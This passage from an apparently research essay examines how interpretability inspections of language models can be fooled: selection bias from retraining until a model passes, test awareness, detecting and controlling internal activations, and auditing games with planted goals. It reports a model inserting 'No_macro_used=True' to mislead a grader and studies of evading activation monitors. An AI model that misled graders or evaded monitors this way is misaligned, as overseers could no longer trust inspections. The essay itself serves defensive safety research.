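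The same study split the activation vectors for various concepts into a part the J-lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part typically made up 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing that part with another concept's put that second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%. So a small part of the vector accounts for most of what the model can put into words, and tools that produce words may reveal little about the rest.

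Misreadings like these can make a harmless model look dangerous as easily as they can make a dangerous model look harmless, unless the researchers' own expectations bias the readings. Selection, by contrast, pushes the errors in one direction.

### Selecting for a clean inspection

Olah and his coauthors saw a danger in training a model on feedback from an interpretability tool: "we are optimizing our model to look the way we want". The same thing can happen when the tool isn't used in training. According to evhub, Olah's highest-ranked use of interpretability was as a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot. Developers inspect a model before release, and if it has learned something dangerous, they throw it away and train another. evhub noted that this helps as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. But retrying can favour models that the tools misjudge, even if no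 model tries to deceive them.

Suppose a share b of training runs produces a model with a hidden unwanted goal. The inspection rejects such a bad model with probability d and a sound one with probability f. If the developer trains new models until one passes, the chance that this one is bad is

P(bad | passed) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

With a fairly good inspection, where d is 90% and f is 5%, the results depend heavily on b:

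| Share of runs that go wrong | Average attempts until a model passes | Chance that the passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 95% | 7.0 | 67% |

In the top row, the inspection cuts the risk from 20% to under 3%, so it is well worth doing. In the bottom row, two thirds of the models that pass are bad. The developer doesn't know b, but six failures before a pass are strong evidence that it is high. A lab that reports only the final pass omits the most informative part of the record.

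Bad models also differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose the inspection catches 99% of an obvious kind, which makes up nine in ten bad models, and 10% of a subtler kind, which makes up the rest. It then catches 90% of bad models overall. But about nine in ten of the bad models that pass are the subtler kind, and a second inspection of the same type, on new inputs, would catch only 18% of the models that passed. The detection rate falls even though no model did anything to hide, because the developer has already discarded most of the models that the tool can easily detect.

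A few retries can find an existing blind spot in a tool but can't build an elaborate disguise, because choosing among ten models can hardly favour a trait that turns up by chance in one run out of a million. Training on the tool's score is far more powerful because it adjusts every weight at every step. Retrying becomes more powerful, and closer to training, if developers keep the recipe behind the model that came closest to passing, alter it and try again. Small changes then add up from one model to the next, as they do in animal breeding.

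This could happen even with sensible checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use future pre-release audits to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model suspects a test without mentioning it. If a model scores high and its developers change the training data until the score falls, the new model may suspect tests less often, or it may represent the suspicion in a way that the NLA doesn't put into words. The score would fall in either case. None of the studies here measures how much selection of this kind has already happened.

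A lab can reduce the problem by looking for the cause when a model fails an inspection, as Anthropic's team did in tracing replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. It can also reserve at least one inspection tool for the end and never use that tool to decide which model to keep.

### Recognising a test

To mislead researchers on purpose, a model would at least have to recognise that someone is studying it and be able to control its activations. The best evidence on recognition still comes from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to find that the model suspected a test without saying so in more than 5% of transcripts on seven evaluations. Some of the NLA's explanations were explicit, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", and on one coding benchmark they sometimes included the benchmark's name.

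These percentages are not calibrated. The researchers warn that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. A transcript counts if even one of fifty explanations refers to a test, so the figure depends on how many tokens they chose to read. If each explanation had a one in a thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be counted wrongly. A score just above the threshold may therefore be noise, though the steering and realism tests make the measure as a whole harder to dismiss.

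A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" during alignment tests could lead the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to influencing an inspector. The model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's explanations described reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's visible text contained none of this reasoning. Such explanations often get details wrong, so the motive is less certain than the act. If they are right, the model tried to shape a grader's conclusion through text it wrote. An internals-only study doesn't let the model write text.

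Recognising a benchmark question is also much easier for a model than recognising that someone is recording layer 20, because benchmark questions have a distinctive style, while recording doesn't change the input text. But the model might not need to know about the recording to affect the results. If it has learned to behave well in anything that looks like a test, researchers who feed it shutdown scenarios and deception puzzles may get the activations of a well-behaved model. Ordinary text is less likely to cause this, but it is also less likely to make the model represent anything worrying.

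### Noticing a change inside

Several experiments test whether a model can detect changes in its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked them whether they noticed one. The injected vector was the activation for a request such as "Tell me about dust", minus the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept correctly and reported an injection before using the word itself. The ordering requirement rules out cases where the model infers the injection from seeing that it has written about dust.

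Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. But models that had only learned to predict text did no better than their own false alarm rates. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

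The results depend a lot on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied noticing the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even when the model's text denied the injection, the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. This supports reading internals, since they contained accurate information that was missing from the text.

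Results also depend on the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model detected 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32% of trials. A simple regression on the injected vectors explained 44% of the variation, so a single success rate depends on both the choice of vectors and the model.

These findings matter for an internals-only study only when researchers intervene, because recording activations doesn't alter them and so leaves the model nothing to detect. Steering and patching change the computation, and a model that detects the change has evidence that someone is experimenting on it. It might also counteract the change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models off their task and found that Llama-3.3-70B recovered partway through its reply in 3.8% of cases while the steering was still on, compared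 with under 1% for smaller models. Without sampling there is no reply in which to recover, but a weak steering effect could still mean that the model is counteracting the change.

### Changing activations on request

Current models can represent one thing while writing another. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as an instruction. Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect, so mentioning the word positively doesn't explain the result. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation had returned to its normal level by the final layer.

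Models can also do simple work internally while writing unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Suppressing a concept was harder. A model told to ignore something still represented it more often than a model whose prompt didn't mention it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one.

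*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that takes images. The model produced a fixed sentence about a photo while instructed either to imagine an object or not to think about it. At some layers, the object's representation was stronger under the instruction to imagine it for 95% to 99% of concepts. For an unrelated object's representation, the share was 35% to 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

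In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned tasks of this kind into a benchmark for 25 open models. On a scale from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control), the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Size made no clear difference. The small and fairly old Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and within most families the newer models scored lower. Yet in two Olmo models the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training aimed to improve this control.

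Practically no model could confine a concept to a particular layer when asked. That is somewhat reassuring for researchers who choose a layer after recording, but a model that changes many layers at once wouldn't need to guess which one they will pick. Studies of whether models can control their activations to evade monitors that read them have had mixed results, from partial success on simple tasks to almost none.

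### Learning from a score

In all of these tests, the prompt specifies what the model should represent. To influence an unfamiliar tool, a model would have to learn, without being told, which internal changes affect the tool's readings. To test whether models can do this, researchers have borrowed neurofeedback from neuroscience, in which a person sees a number computed from their brain activity and tries to raise it, often without knowing what it measures.

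*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) tested whether a language model can control its own activations. The researchers showed a model example sentences with labels computed from its activations, then asked it to produce activations that matched a given label. The model could do this for some directions in its activation space.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could do this without any access to its activations. If the examples with one label all describe kind acts, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and so could anyone who read the examples. They therefore made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and told it only its score. In some sessions a higher score meant a more positive internal representation, in others a more negative one, and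 in the rest the scores were random.

If the models could really control the representation, it should have moved in opposite directions in the first two kinds of session. On the sentiment data, it became more positive in all three kinds, including the one with random scores. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across the four models and three datasets.

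Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, largely explained the disagreement. They used 42 measures of activations, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text, and scored them on a scale of roughly 100 points. Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points when it wrote its own sentences. A different model of similar ability moved Gemma's scores about as much by writing sentences for Gemma to read. So the successes came at least partly from learning which sentences score well.

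They then held the sentence fixed for ten open models and compared instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it, subtracting the effect of random scores. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4, while the other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. A few models seem to have the ability, but only barely. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect the two instructions differently. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so more capable ones may do better.

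An internals-only study can't include this kind of feedback loop because its inputs are fixed in advance, and the score shown in the second turn depends on activations from the first. Researchers also have no reason to tell the model which direction they want. Any skill at controlling its activations would therefore have to come from training.

### What nobody has shown

None of these experiments shows a model using only its internals to change what a person believes. In the experiments on control, a program measured a vector, and no one tested whether a human reader reached the conclusion the model favoured. Influencing a reader this way would take much more than representing aquariums while copying a sentence, because the model would also have to know which pattern would lead the reader to the conclusion it wanted. In most of the experiments, the prompt specified what to represent.

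The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that it can't happen, since hardly anyone has looked. Present results don't give a clear forecast either. The most capable Claude models Lindsey tested were also the best at noticing injected concepts, which suggests this ability will grow. But the models Kowalski and colleagues compared showed no such trend in their control of activations. A far more capable future model might do things that none of these tests would predict, but measurements on a 27-billion-parameter model can neither support nor refute that claim.

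### Can internals show that a model is honest?

In 2025 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception, even if models never hide anything. Nanda had once accepted the argument that researchers should look for deception in a clever AI's internals, because it can say whatever people want to hear but can't so easily fake its thoughts. Nanda now thought this argument held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

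Current interpretability tools miss features and misdescribe others. Researchers have no correct answer to compare their explanations with, so they can't tell how much they are missing. Models probably contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy, half-learned rules, and nobody knows for sure whether deception would belong to the structure or the rules. Most importantly, it is hard to prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism, because even if researchers understood 99% of the model, such a mechanism could be in the remaining 1%.

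One possible reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could, in principle, run only that part and discard the rest, but current explanations cover far less. A more promising reply is that people need only a rough idea of whether a model is becoming more or less deceptive. This assumes that the measurable part of deception rises and falls with the rest, and selecting models by inspecting their internals could break that link.

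Nanda's argument seems right for declaring a model safe but much weaker for finding one dangerous, because a clear sign of a hidden aim can be valuable even if the method that found it misses most others. Nanda also thought that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to be highly reliable for superintelligence, and recommended combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If an internal test and a behavioural test each miss 10% of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. Internals-only study gives up most behavioural tests, so researchers have to find that independence among tools that all read the same activations.

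### Keeping the interpretation honest

The easiest safeguard is to write down predictions before looking at the results. Before the test with the rigged calculation tool, for example, researchers could have written down that a plan to deceive should show up before the answer, and that a mention of deception only at the answer wouldn't count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar in the audit of the model with hidden biases by freezing their grading rules before applying them to all the runs.

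Written predictions mainly guard against researchers seeing what they expect to see, and do little against selection. If a lab discarded models until one passed, the prediction that this model will look harmless will probably come true.

A lab can help catch misreadings by giving two teams the same recordings and having each choose its own methods and report without seeing the other's work. If one team labels a feature "fraud" and the other "surprise", the lab learns that neither label is safe to use. Agreement is harder to interpret. The NLA's explanations generally agreed well with sparse autoencoder features, although many of the explanations' specific claims about the text were false. The features tended to be broader than the claims, so they could confirm that a passage was about Korean history but not that it cited a particular chronicle. Evidence from outside the activations, such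 as the training data, is a better check when a lab has it.

The most direct check is whether a team can find something deliberately hidden in a model. evhub describes an "auditing game" from Olah's group in which one researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that pictures containing both a dog and a cat are classified as rifles. Another researcher then has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. A lab could mix altered and untouched models with the suspect model and not tell the team which is which. This would show how often the team misses a planted goal and how often it reports one that isn't there. Some of the altered models should already have passed an earlier inspection, because the suspect model probably has too.

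Even a team that finds all 20 of 20 planted goals could have a true miss rate of 14%, since a team with that miss rate would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. To support a miss rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence, it would need to test about 3,000 planted models without a miss.

Planted goals are also likely to be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model further on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, which simple tools can detect. A goal that formed gradually over the whole of training might not leave such obvious traces. Good results on planted goals therefore probably overstate a team's ability to find natural ones, but a team that misses planted goals has a clear reason not to trust its verdict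 on the real model.
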